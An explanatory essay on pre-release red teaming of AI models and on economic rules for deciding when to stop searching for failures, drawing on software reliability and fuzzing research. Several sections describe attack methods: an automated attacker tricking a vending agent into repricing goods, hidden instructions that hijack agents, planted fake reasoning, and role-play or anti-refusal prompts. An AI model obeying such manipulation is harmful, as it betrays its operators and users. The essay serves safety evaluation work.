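# How much a developer should spend searching for failures before releasing an AI model

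## What a search for failures before release involves

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, test each model before releasing it to the public. In part of this testing, usually called red teaming, people or automated attackers deliberately try to make the model do what its developer wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for a poison or sending a user's private files to a stranger. The aim is to find and fix the model's weaknesses. The term comes from American war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security, where red teams attack a network as an intruder would. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security policy, reported in 2025 that the term's meaning had become less clear along the way.

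The search costs money and can delay a release. Testers never reach a point where they can declare a model free of faults, so every developer has to decide when to stop.

### A vending machine as an example

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. One such agent, built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company used an automated attacker against this agent. The attacker practised on a simulated copy before attacking the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

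Each of these is a failure, meaning an output or action that the developer would want to prevent. Poor work alone, such as a vending agent forgetting to reorder crisps, does not qualify. *X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for attacking personal-assistant agents, counts unauthorised actions and unintended changes to data as harmful, but not unfinished tasks that cause no harm.

An attempt is one try at producing a failure, and can be a single prompt, agent run or generated input. A failure type is a group of failures with the same cause or route, which testers count once no matter how often they trigger it. Suppose the vending agent follows instructions from anyone who claims to be the manager. An attacker could use this to reprice the crisps, the cola and the headphones, which would count as three failures of one type. If text hidden in a supplier's web page can also steer the agent, that is a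 second type, because checking the manager's identity would not prevent it.

Expected harm is the probability of each possible failure times the damage it would do, added up over all possible failures. In an invented example, forged messages have a 1 in 10 chance of costing the owner $300 over the next year, and the hidden text has a 1 in 100 chance of costing $10,000. The expected harm is $30 plus $100, or $130, and most of it comes from the rarer event. Residual risk is the probability or expected harm of the failures that remain when the search stops. If testers find only the forged messages and the developer repairs that weakness completely, the residual risk is $100. The developer cannot calculate this figure from its test results, because nobody has found the hidden text weakness.

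### From choosing the harms to the release decision

*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes a fictional social media service, used mostly by children, that wants to add a chatbot. The service first chooses a harm to look for, which is content that encourages eating disorders. A specialist helps it decide which content counts. The team then invents users to imitate, among them a child who stumbles on such content while asking about exercise and a child with an eating disorder who looks for it using code words.

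The instructions given to testers limit what they are likely to find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods and found instructions that ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They then ran 22,500 attacks on five models, varying the instructions while keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included worked examples, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The attackers were AI agents, so the effects on human testers may differ in size. But both human and AI testers are unlikely to find a harm that their instructions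 steer them away from, and the results won't show whether the model is safe from that harm or the testers missed it.

Next, the testers try to make the model fail. Ofcom's fictional team writes prompts by hand and has a language model vary them until there are 10,000. Some prompts ask the chatbot to play a character. Others tell it to begin its reply by agreeing, or not to use the usual phrases of refusal.

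Somebody then has to judge the outputs. For the vending machine this is easy, since the price either changed or did not. Text is much harder to judge. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on identical responses. Of 520 responses from one model, one judge counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%. A human annotator, whose labels are only one reference point, counted 5.0%. The judge with the lower count missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while the one with the higher count flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The two also disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that the study reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness.

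Grouping confirmed failures by type can reduce the count much further. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated search of 180 seconds produced 26 reports, of which five were real attacks, all of one type. Three simpler searches of 60 seconds each produced 7 reports in total, of which three were real attacks, of two types. The long search produced nearly four times as many reports but found fewer types, so which approach a developer prefers depends on what it counts. These results come from single runs and are too few to rank the methods. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) guards against inflated counts by including only unique, validated weaknesses. It also checks whether each can be triggered again and has experts audit a sample for false alarms.

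Developers can repair the failures they find by retraining the model or by adding filters that block certain requests or answers. Ofcom's service adds filters for role-play prompts and for distressing images, the two weak points that its search exposed. Experts told Ofcom that some real firms skip this step because they are eager to launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a fuller version of this cycle. Over several months, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed product settings in response to some reports and retrained its monitoring software in response to others, and the institute attacked again.

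Retesting involves repeating old attacks to check whether the repairs hold and trying new ones to find new types of failure. For checking repairs, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends turning human testers' findings into automated tests, which are quick and cheap to rerun. OpenAI did both kinds of retesting for its model GPT-6 Astra, replaying jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier testing and running new rounds of automated red teaming.

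Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Ofcom's service holds its chatbot back until the new filters work, and Ofcom advises firms to keep open the option of cancelling a launch. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a few users and then to more. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and made wider access to models of that strength conditional on better safeguards. Two months later it put Claude Fable 5 on general release. By then, participants in a public bounty programme had made about 100,000 attempts on Fable 5 and, as SC Media reported, found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for particular tasks. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release",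 a judgement that the number of attempts alone could not settle.

### Who does the searching

A developer's own staff can start searching earliest. They know how the system works and can test versions that the company cannot show to outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. Ahmad and colleagues also have staff examine a model before outside testers do, so that the outside testers know where to look.

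Hired experts bring knowledge that staff lack. Scientists tested how well OpenAI's o1 models could draft biological experiment protocols, which a lay tester could not have judged. Some tests also require knowledge of a language and its local politics. Ofcom describes native speakers who tested models for Bengali hate speech with phrases that Bangladeshi nationalists use against Hindus. People are also good at noticing problems they weren't asked to look for. Outside testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. But human testers get tired, and qualified ones are in limited supply. Ahmad and colleagues expect the shortage to grow, since judging a more capable model takes a more knowledgeable human.

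Automated attackers can make many attempts and keep going. GPT-Red, the attacker that broke the vending machine, sends a prompt, observes the response and revises. OpenAI trained it against a set of defending models and rewarded it for each valid failure, so it had to find new attacks as the defenders improved. In a test where attackers hid instructions in material that an agent reads, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. Those scenarios specified the goal in advance, which favors an automated attacker. But an early version also found a new class of attack, which planted fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own.

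Some of the search may be done by third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer's control that test a model or review the developer's tests. Their independence makes a favourable result easier to believe. They may also combine skills in unusual ways. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The centre at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, it could take control of the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

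Bounty hunters are members of the public whom the developer pays for each valid find, so they bear the risk of wasted effort. Snap, the social media company, paid hackers this way and was surprised that many who beat its filters knew little about AI. What bounty hunters look for depends on what earns a reward. OpenAI's (2026) public safety bounty requires an attack that hijacks an agent to work at least 50% of the time, and it excludes ordinary jailbreaks. A hijack that works one time in ten therefore earns nothing, although an attacker could try it ten times.

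### Measuring capabilities is a different job

Developers also test what a model can do, often from the same budget as the search for failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the two in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model could do before the developer adds safeguards, such as how far it could help someone make a pathogen. A safeguard evaluation tests whether anyone can still get that help once the safeguards are in place. The office vending agent has the capability to change prices, and it fails if a stranger can make it do so.

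Anthropic reports the two separately in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the safety document published with the models. Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing software exploits. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detect such requests and pass them to the older model. To test whether an attacker could defeat those safeguards, Anthropic also had people inside and outside the company try.

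Both kinds of test help estimate expected harm. Capability measurement mostly informs the size of the damage, and the search for failures informs its probability. Spending on one is therefore a poor substitute for spending on the other, yet CSET found that people often use the two terms interchangeably. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automation also blurs the line between red teaming and benchmarking, in which testers give every model the same fixed list of prompts. A fixed list is good for comparing models, but running it again does little to uncover routes that nobody thought of when writing it.

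### Why no search is complete

The number of possible inputs is effectively unlimited. A language model reads text as a sequence of word fragments, and a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about 10^94 different prompts that are only 20 fragments long. Most of these are gibberish, but real prompts are far longer, conversations have multiple turns, and an agent also reads web pages and emails that strangers wrote. Ofcom concludes that red teamers cannot discover every vulnerability, and one expert told it that testers struggle to match malicious users who will spend hours on a single target.

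Trying a prompt once does not show how a model will respond to it every time, because models choose their words partly by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, under varying settings for randomness. Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, help partially or comply fully changed between tries for 18% to 28% of the requests. Decisions varied most on requests for copyrighted text, where the right answer is unclear, and some of the variation came from the automated judge. Larger commercial models may be steadier, but the following arithmetic applies to any model that samples its answers. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given failure on one try. If that is 1%, a single try misses the failure 99% of the time, and a hundred independent tries still miss it about 37% of the time.

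A search can therefore prove that a weakness exists, but not that there are none. CSET adds that any result goes out of date as soon as the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the tools around it. How much searching is enough therefore depends on whether another round would prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

A search takes money, computing power, expert time and calendar time. The money pays for staff, outside testers, bounties and research into the harms. Computing power is needed to run the attacks and the automated judges. In 2024 Ofcom left it out of its cost estimate because it judged it unlikely to matter for most services. Two years later OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that kind, so the amount is no longer small for a leading developer. Expert time is a separate constraint because few people can tell whether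 a protocol for growing a pathogen would work, and a larger budget does not quickly produce more of them. Calendar time is also limited. A developer can rent more computers at short notice, but it must wait for its engineers to finish a repair before retesting it, and a fixed launch date can end a search before the money runs out.

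## When one more dollar of searching is worth spending

Let *s* be the total amount, in dollars, that a developer spends on a search. Waiting has a price as well, since a model that is still in testing earns nothing and helps nobody. Let *D(s)* be the cost of the delay, which usually grows with the size of the search. Let *H(s)* be the residual risk, also in dollars, once the developer has spent *s* and repaired what it found. The best budget is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

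s + D(s) + H(s)

*H* includes harm to anyone. A developer that counts only the part it would have to pay for will arrive at a smaller budget.

### The stopping condition

Spending one more dollar adds a dollar to *s*, adds something to *D* and takes something off *H*. It is worth spending if it takes more off *H* than it adds to the other two. Writing D′ and H′ for the change in each per extra dollar, the best budget is where

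−H′(s) = 1 + D′(s)

If delay costs nothing, the developer should stop when the next dollar would remove less than a dollar of expected harm. If each dollar of searching also adds 50 cents in delay costs, the next dollar has to remove at least $1.50 of expected harm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to security budgets, applies the same test in $1 million steps, with a firm continuing to spend as long as the next million would save it more than a million.

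How much harm one more dollar of searching prevents depends on how many new failure types it finds, how much expected harm each carries, and how much of that harm the repair prevents. The number of new types found per unit of effort is the marginal discovery rate, which is the slope of the discovery curve, a plot of distinct failure types found against effort. A falling discovery rate alone does not justify stopping, because repairing one severe failure can prevent more harm than repairing a hundred trivial ones.

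The test also assumes diminishing returns, so that once a dollar of searching fails to pay for itself, no later dollar does. Start-up costs break this pattern. OpenAI had to train GPT-Red before it could find any failures, so the first dollars spent on training removed no harm. The developer then has to compare the total cost of the search, including start-up, with the harm it would face without searching.

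### Finds that change nothing

Finding a failure reduces *H* only if somebody acts on it. The hidden-text weakness in the vending machine had an expected harm of $100. If a complete repair costs $40, finding the weakness is worth $60. If the repair costs $150, the owner is better off not making it, and finding the weakness is worth nothing unless it changes the decision to use the machine.

A test can be worth a lot if it changes the decision to launch. Suppose a launch would bring in $5 million, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a failure that can't be repaired and would do $30 million of damage. Without a test, the developer would launch, because it expects to come out $2 million ahead. A test that is certain to reveal the failure would let it cancel in the one case in ten where launching would lose a net $25 million, so the test is worth up to $2.5 million. If the launch would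 bring in $40 million, the developer would come out ahead even with the failure. It would launch whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

Before paying for a round of testing, a developer can ask which results would change its plans. Testing in the last week before a fixed launch date, when no engineers are free to fix what it finds, is hard to justify however many failures turn up, unless the company can use the results to decide what to watch for after release.

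### Two curves with the same stakes

The best budget depends on how fast the expected harm, *H*, falls as search spending, *s*, rises. This example is in millions of dollars and ignores delay. Without any search, the expected harm is 100. On an exponential curve, H = 100e^(−0.5s), each extra million removes about 39% of the remaining harm. On a hyperbolic curve, H = 100/(1+s), each extra million removes a smaller percentage than the one before.

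For the exponential curve, the next dollar removes a dollar of harm when 50e^(−0.5s) = 1, which gives s = 2 ln 50, or about 7.8. For the hyperbolic curve, this happens when 100/(1+s)² = 1, which gives s = 9. Raising the stakes tenfold multiplies the left side of both equations by ten.

| Expected harm without a search | Curve | Best spend | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Exponential | 7.8 | 2 |
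| 100 | Hyperbolic | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | Exponential | 12.4 | 2 |
| 1,000 | Hyperbolic | 30.6 | 31.6 |

The budget grows far more slowly than the stakes. On the exponential curve, every tenfold increase in the stakes adds $4.6 million to the budget, and the remaining harm stays at $2 million. On the hyperbolic curve, the budget grows roughly with the square root of the stakes, so a tenfold increase in the stakes a little more than triples both the budget and the remaining harm.

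A developer may not be able to tell early on which curve it is on. With $100 million at stake, $3 million of searching leaves a residual risk of $22 million on the exponential curve and $25 million on the hyperbolic one, and no developer can measure residual risk that finely. Confusing the curves hardly matters at these stakes. A developer that stops at $7.8 million when the true curve is hyperbolic ends up with a total cost of $19.2 million, against a possible $19 million. With $1,000 million at stake, the same mistake means stopping at $12.4 million, for a total cost of $87 million instead of $62 million. The opposite mistake, spending $30.6 million when the curve is exponential, wastes about $16 million. A developer that cannot tell the curves apart and thinks them equally likely should therefore lean towards the larger budget.

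Delay reduces the amount worth spending on the search. If each $1 million of searching also costs $1 million in delay, the next $1 million must remove at least $2 million of harm to be worth spending. With $100 million at stake, the best spend falls to $6.4 million on the exponential curve and $6.1 million on the hyperbolic one.

### When to release software

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In *Optimum release time for software systems based on reliability and cost criteria* (1980), Okumoto and Goel asked when a company should stop testing a program and ship it. In their fault model, a program has an expected total of *a* faults and testing finds each one at a rate *b*, so the expected number found by time *t* is a(1 − e^(−bt)). Testing finds faults more and more slowly because fewer are left.

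Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, set out the costs. Removing a fault costs c1 during testing and a larger amount, c2, after release. Testing costs c3 per unit of time. At time *t*, testers are finding ab·e^(−bt) faults per unit of time, and each find saves c2 − c1. The best moment to release is when this saving has fallen to c3:

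t = (1/b) · ln( ab(c2 − c1) / c3 )

This is the same stopping condition as before, with testing time in place of dollars. When it is met, the expected number of faults left is c3 / (b(c2 − c1)), however many the program had at the start. Under the exponential curve above, the harm left also doesn't depend on the starting amount, which is why it is $2 million at either level of stakes.

*Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) describes two extreme cases of the formula. If testing, or the delay it causes, costs too much from the outset, the best plan is not to test. If repairs after release are very expensive relative to the system's usefulness, the best release date is the end of the product's life, which means never using it.

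Applying the formula during testing is harder than deriving it, because testers have to estimate *a* and *b* from the faults they have found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed a published record of 397 faults, updating the estimates every 500 time units. They used invented costs of $100 for an early repair, $15,000 for a late one and $20 for each unit of testing time. The formula first indicated release at time 30,500, which would have cost $2.32 million, 21% more than the true minimum. Waiting until 51,000 would have cut the excess to 0.3%. Testers could not have known in advance to wait exactly that long, and the calculation assumes there were no faults beyond the 397 recorded. Still, the error was costly enough that Nagaraju and Fiondella suggest releasing only after the formula has indicated it several times in a row.

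### Stopping on the evidence so far

Dalal and Mallows, in a paper of 1988, treated the number of bugs as unknown and let the decision depend on the finds as they came in. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note with the same title as their paper, explains the rule. Let *k* be the number of bugs found by day *t*, μ the rate at which testing finds each bug, *f* the cost of another day of testing and delay, and *c* the saving from fixing a bug before release instead of after it. The company should ship as soon as

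k ≤ (f/c) · (e^(μt) − 1)/μ

After *t* days, testers should have found a share 1 − e^(−μt) of the bugs, so if they have found *k*, about k/(e^(μt) − 1) are still hidden. Multiplying this number by μ gives how many they can expect to find in the next day, and multiplying that by *c* gives the expected saving. This is why testing stops when the saving is no more than *f*.

The note applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, where each early fix saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. Under the rule, testing stopped on day 82, with 989 bugs found and a correctly estimated 261 left. About a fifth of the bugs remained because, by then, looking for them cost more than repairing them later. If each early fix saved the full cost of a day's testing, testing would take about twice as long and leave only about 52 bugs.

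Fixing most software bugs late just costs more than fixing them early, but fixing a model after it has told someone how to make a poison does not undo the damage. An AI developer that uses the rule has to include that damage in *c*, which makes *c* much larger and much harder to estimate.

Dalal and Mallows themselves identified another weak point in their earlier work, which assumes that testers already know how quickly testing finds faults. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) describes this assumption as crucial and adds ways to update the rate during testing when it is unknown or drifts. The assumption is reasonable when the same team tests one similar piece of software after another. A developer that uses a new automated attacker on a new model has no such history, so it depends on these updates from the start.

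Estimates are poor when few failures have been found. In *Software Testing*, Yen, Banks and colleagues (1998) used simulations to compare fixed testing budgets with a rule for when to stop, which Starr devised in 1974 for proofreaders. On programs with 10 bugs, some easy to find and some hard, Starr's rule ran for 4,380 passes on average and lost money, while a fixed budget of 100 passes made a profit. On programs with 150 such bugs, the rule earned slightly more than any of the fixed budgets, although the bugs it missed were worth twice as much as those missed in 5,000 passes. Each figure is an average of only ten runs.

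Yen and colleagues also warn that the search can stop too early. If the first bugs found are all minor, the rule's estimate of the average bug's cost will be too low, and the search will end while expensive bugs remain. A red team whose first hundred finds are all rude jokes could stop too early for the same reason, because those finds are little evidence of how much damage a rare failure could do.

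### The 37% bound

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of data. An attack on the data succeeds with probability *v*. The potential loss is *L*, which already allows for the chance that nobody attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending *z* lowers the probability of a successful attack to S(z, v), and the firm chooses the *z* that maximises

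[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Again, the firm should stop when the last dollar removes a dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two families of curves that include both curves in the worked example, the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. On the exponential curve, the best spend reaches that limit when it is $2 million and the expected harm is $5.4 million. On the hyperbolic curve, it never exceeds 25%. With $100 million at stake, the best spends are $7.8 million and $9 million, far below either percentage, so the 37% limit is a poor guide to the actual budget.

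The result depends on several assumptions. Each dollar buys less protection than the one before, and no finite amount eliminates the risk. The firm already has some security in place, so new spending has no start-up cost. The firm faces one threat, which would cause a fixed, finite loss.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) showed that the limit holds for every log-convex curve, meaning one on which each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the last one did. Suppose the firm stops after spending *x*, with an expected loss of *R* left. Its last dollar reduced the expected loss by one dollar, which is a share 1/R of what remained. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the expected loss must have started at R·e^(x/R) or more. The spend is therefore at most (x/R)·e^(−x/R) times the starting loss, and that multiplier is never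 larger than 1/e.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit applied to all curves that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found that it does not. His counterexamples start from threats that a firm can eliminate completely if it spends enough. Suppose an expected loss of $10 million falls as 10(1 − z/10)², where z is spending in millions of dollars, and reaches zero at $10 million. The best spend is $5 million, half of the original expected loss, and it leaves an expected loss of $2.5 million. On this curve each dollar removes a larger share of the remaining risk than the one before, which breaks Lelarge's condition. The exponent must be slightly above 2 to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's smoothness requirements, so the best spend on such curves approaches 50% but does not reach it. Without the requirement that the curve's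 second derivative be continuous, the best spend can approach 100%. Willemson credits Hausken with earlier counterexamples, which departed further from the original assumptions.

A search for AI failures could follow a curve like Willemson's if the system had a short list of weaknesses and the developer could fix every one. An agent with three tools and strict permissions might come close to meeting these conditions, but a general chatbot probably does not, because its possible inputs are practically unlimited.

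The limit can also fail because attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs against rewards. In that model, the best defensive budget can jump between zero and an amount as large as the entire potential loss when the system's initial vulnerability changes.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the largest risk does not always deserve the most money, which may be more useful to a developer dividing a budget between harms. *Investing in Cybersecurity* gives an example with two data sets worth $100 million each, one with an 80% chance of a breach and the other with a 20% chance. The first million dollars spent on the more exposed set cuts its expected loss from $80 million to $10 million, but a fourth million would save less than it costs. The less exposed set starts with an expected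 loss of only $20 million, but spending reduces it more slowly, and the fourth million still breaks even. The larger risk therefore receives $3 million and the smaller one $4 million. How an AI developer should divide a search budget likewise depends on how much the next dollar would reduce the expected loss from each harm, not just on the size of each harm.

### Losses that are unknown or unbounded

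All of these models require a figure for the loss. An owner can estimate one for a shop's vending machine, but estimates for an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

Underestimating the stakes costs a developer more than overestimating them by the same factor. On the hyperbolic curve, a developer that plans for stakes of $100 million when they are really $1 billion spends $9 million and ends up about $47 million worse off than if it had planned for the true stakes. One that plans for $1 billion when the stakes are $100 million ends up about $15 million worse off. If a developer considers the two equally likely, it should plan for their average, $550 million, and spend about $22 million.

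Averaging stops working when the largest losses dominate. If a loss ten times as large is always one-tenth as likely, losses between $10 million and $100 million add as much to expected harm as losses between $1 million and $10 million, and so does each further tenfold range. The total keeps growing as the developer includes larger losses, so *H* and the budget depend mainly on the largest loss included.

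Gordon and Loeb avoid this difficulty by assuming that the loss is smaller than some very large number, and they exclude catastrophes and the protection of national assets. They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a certain loss of $1 million as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 billion. Gordon and Loeb consider risk neutrality unrealistic for catastrophic losses, and note that a firm that dislikes risk should spend more.

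Software engineers often set a required level of reliability instead and look for the cheapest way to reach it. An AI developer could likewise set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and search for failures until it had good evidence that the probability was below that maximum. The developer would not need to put a dollar value on the catastrophe, but somebody would still have to choose the maximum, and if it is very low, showing that the model meets it may take more testing than anyone can afford.

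The developer can also decide not to release the model. With $1 billion at stake and failures following the hyperbolic curve, even the best search costs $30.6 million and leaves $31.6 million of expected harm. If releasing the model is worth less than the sum of these, $62.2 million, the developer should cancel the project before it starts searching.

### Failures with a common cause

Lelarge justifies his condition by treating protections as independent. If one protection stops 90% of attacks and another also stops 90%, the two together stop 99%. For red teaming, the equivalent assumption is that a second search method is as likely to find a failure the first one missed as a failure the first one found.

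Search methods often miss the same failures, though. Suppose a model's failures would cause $100 million in expected harm, two automated attackers each miss 10% of that harm, and the developer repairs everything they find. If their misses are independent, adding the second attacker reduces the remaining harm from $10 million to $1 million, so it is worth up to $9 million. If both are built on the same language model and miss exactly the same failures, the second is worth nothing. A developer that assumes independence will overestimate what another similar attacker adds, and may overlook a different kind of tester who would add more.

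When failures share a cause, a search can also look unproductive at first. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe work by Ohba, who argued that faults in a program depend on one another and observed that discoveries followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then faster, then slow again. If harm falls in the same way, and equals 100(1+s)e^(−s) million dollars after s million dollars of searching, the best amount to spend is about $6.5 million, which removes nearly 99% of the harm. But the first $10,000 removes only about $5,000 of harm, and a developer who judged by that return would stop at once. Poor early results are therefore a weak reason to give up on a new method of attack, particularly when testers must first learn how a model behaves.

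Failures can also be linked after release, because an attack that works on one copy of a model usually works on every other copy. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000, the expected harm is $100,000 whether or not their losses are linked. If the losses are independent, about ten customers will be hit. If a single attack hits either all of them or none, there is a 1% chance of losing $10 million at once. A risk-neutral developer would choose the same budget in both cases, but one that could not survive a $10 million loss should spend more in the linked case. Gordon and Loeb did not model a single investment that protects several sets of data with correlated risks. Later research has relaxed other parts of their model, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in bursts.

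### Repairs that create new failures

In the basic model, a repair has no downside. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* points out that fixing a bug often creates new ones, and suggests modeling discoveries as a process in which each event can set off others, rather than as independent events. Nagaraju and Fiondella list release models from the 1990s that already allowed for imperfect repairs. The problem may be worse for language models, because retraining adjusts parameters that the model also uses for its other answers, whereas a programmer can change one line of code and leave the rest alone.

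If, in the exponential example, every repair creates new failures with a fifth of the expected harm it removed, and testers can find these as easily as the old ones, harm falls as 100e^(−0.4s) instead of 100e^(−0.5s). The best spend rises from $7.8 million to $9.2 million because the developer also has to find and fix the failures its repairs create, and $2.5 million of harm remains instead of $2 million. If repairs put back 95% of the harm they remove, the best spend is about $37 million and $40 million of harm remains. Above 98%, no searching is worthwhile unless the developer finds a better way to make repairs or is willing to cancel the release.

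A developer can estimate this percentage by running new attacks after each round of repairs and recording which failures were absent before the repairs. It also needs to keep some money and time to search again after the final repair, or it will release a version of the model that nobody has searched.

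## How fast finds dry up in software fuzzing

The best measurements of how quickly new finds become rarer during a search come from fuzzing, which tests software by automatically running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes or other faults. Each attempt takes a fraction of a second and a crash is easy to recognise, so researchers can plot discoveries over billions of attempts. These curves show how discovery can slow down, though language models may not follow the same pattern.

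### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzers, called black-box fuzzers, feed a program random inputs and make no use of runs that don't crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program's code each input reaches. *UniFuzz* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes how AFL, one of the most popular coverage-guided fuzzers, works. AFL starts from a few sample inputs called seeds. It picks one, decides how many variants to make from it, and creates them by flipping bits, changing numbers or splicing in pieces of other seeds. Then it runs the program on each variant. If the program crashes, AFL saves the variant as evidence of a bug. If the variant reaches new code, AFL adds it to the seeds and later alters it too.

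Suppose a program checks the first four bytes of a file in order and rejects the file at the first wrong one. A black-box fuzzer has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of guessing all four at once. Each correct byte lets the program run slightly further, and a coverage-guided fuzzer detects this, keeps the input and builds on it. It needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total, plus any it wastes altering other parts of the file. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe this as reaching gradually deeper into the code. Fuzzers also rely on sanitizers, which add checks to the program that expose errors that would otherwise pass silently.

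### Two laws of diminishing returns

By 2020 Google was fuzzing its own software and other people's open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines. It had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 other projects. As developers fixed these bugs, the same machines found fewer new ones. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how many more machines it would take to keep finding new bugs at the same rate.

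Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time. Of these, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, and 25 came from a Google test suite in which every program has a known vulnerability. They ran LibFuzzer, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer, on both groups for six hours at a time, and ran AFL on six other programs for at least four days. They repeated each run between 4 and 20 times, counted crashes and known vulnerabilities, and measured code coverage in several ways.

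Their first law is that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If a tester finds one more bug by doubling the machines, finding the next takes another doubling. On the test suite, a straight line relating vulnerabilities found to the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation, over up to eight doublings. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, the fit was just as close but covered only three doublings.

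In some programs, coverage grew less than the law predicts. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On the library libxml2, coverage grew more than predicted because it suddenly began to climb faster. When Böhme and Falk extended the libxml2 runs to 90 days, they found two straight-line phases, so a forecast based on the first would have been too low.

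The second law is that finding the same bugs faster takes only proportionally more machines. One machine needed 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 of the fuzzing runs crash, and 512 machines would need less than a minute.

Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines instead of running all 512. They divided the recorded times, which assumes that machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead. The second law therefore follows from the method and is not an independent finding. The first law is a real finding, but it concerns time. On one machine, each new bug takes several times as long to find as the one before.

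In an example from Böhme and Falk, 25,000 machines stop finding bugs, so Google fuzzes for a month on 2.5 million and finds and fixes five more. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most another five in a month. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, has about a 15% chance of finding one. That looks too low under their own law, since five bugs from a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

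### Why the next bug costs so much

The first law holds when some bugs are vastly easier to trigger than others. Take an invented program with ten bugs. One input in 1,000 triggers the easiest, one in 10,000 the next, and so on down to one in a trillion. A machine that tries 1,000 random inputs per second can expect these results:

| Inputs tried | Time on one machine | Expected bugs found |
|---|---|---|
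| 1 million | 17 minutes | 3.7 |
| 10 million | 2.8 hours | 4.7 |
| 100 million | 28 hours | 5.7 |
| 1 billion | 12 days | 6.7 |
| 10 billion | 116 days | 7.7 |

At any moment the fuzzer has almost certainly found the bugs much easier than those it is now finding, and almost certainly missed the much harder ones. Ten times the effort finds one more bug. Ten machines would find the same 6.7 bugs in 28 hours instead of 12 days, which is the second law, but in those 28 hours they would find only one more bug than a single machine would.

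If each of the ten bugs instead had a 1 in 10 million chance of being triggered by any given input, the machine would find, on average, one bug in the first 17 minutes, six within 2.8 hours and practically all ten within 28 hours. Böhme and Falk point out that their first law fails in such a case. When they simulated 1,000 bugs whose chances spanned many orders of magnitude, they got the same straight lines as in their experiments. They infer that the chances of real bugs are spread in a similar way.

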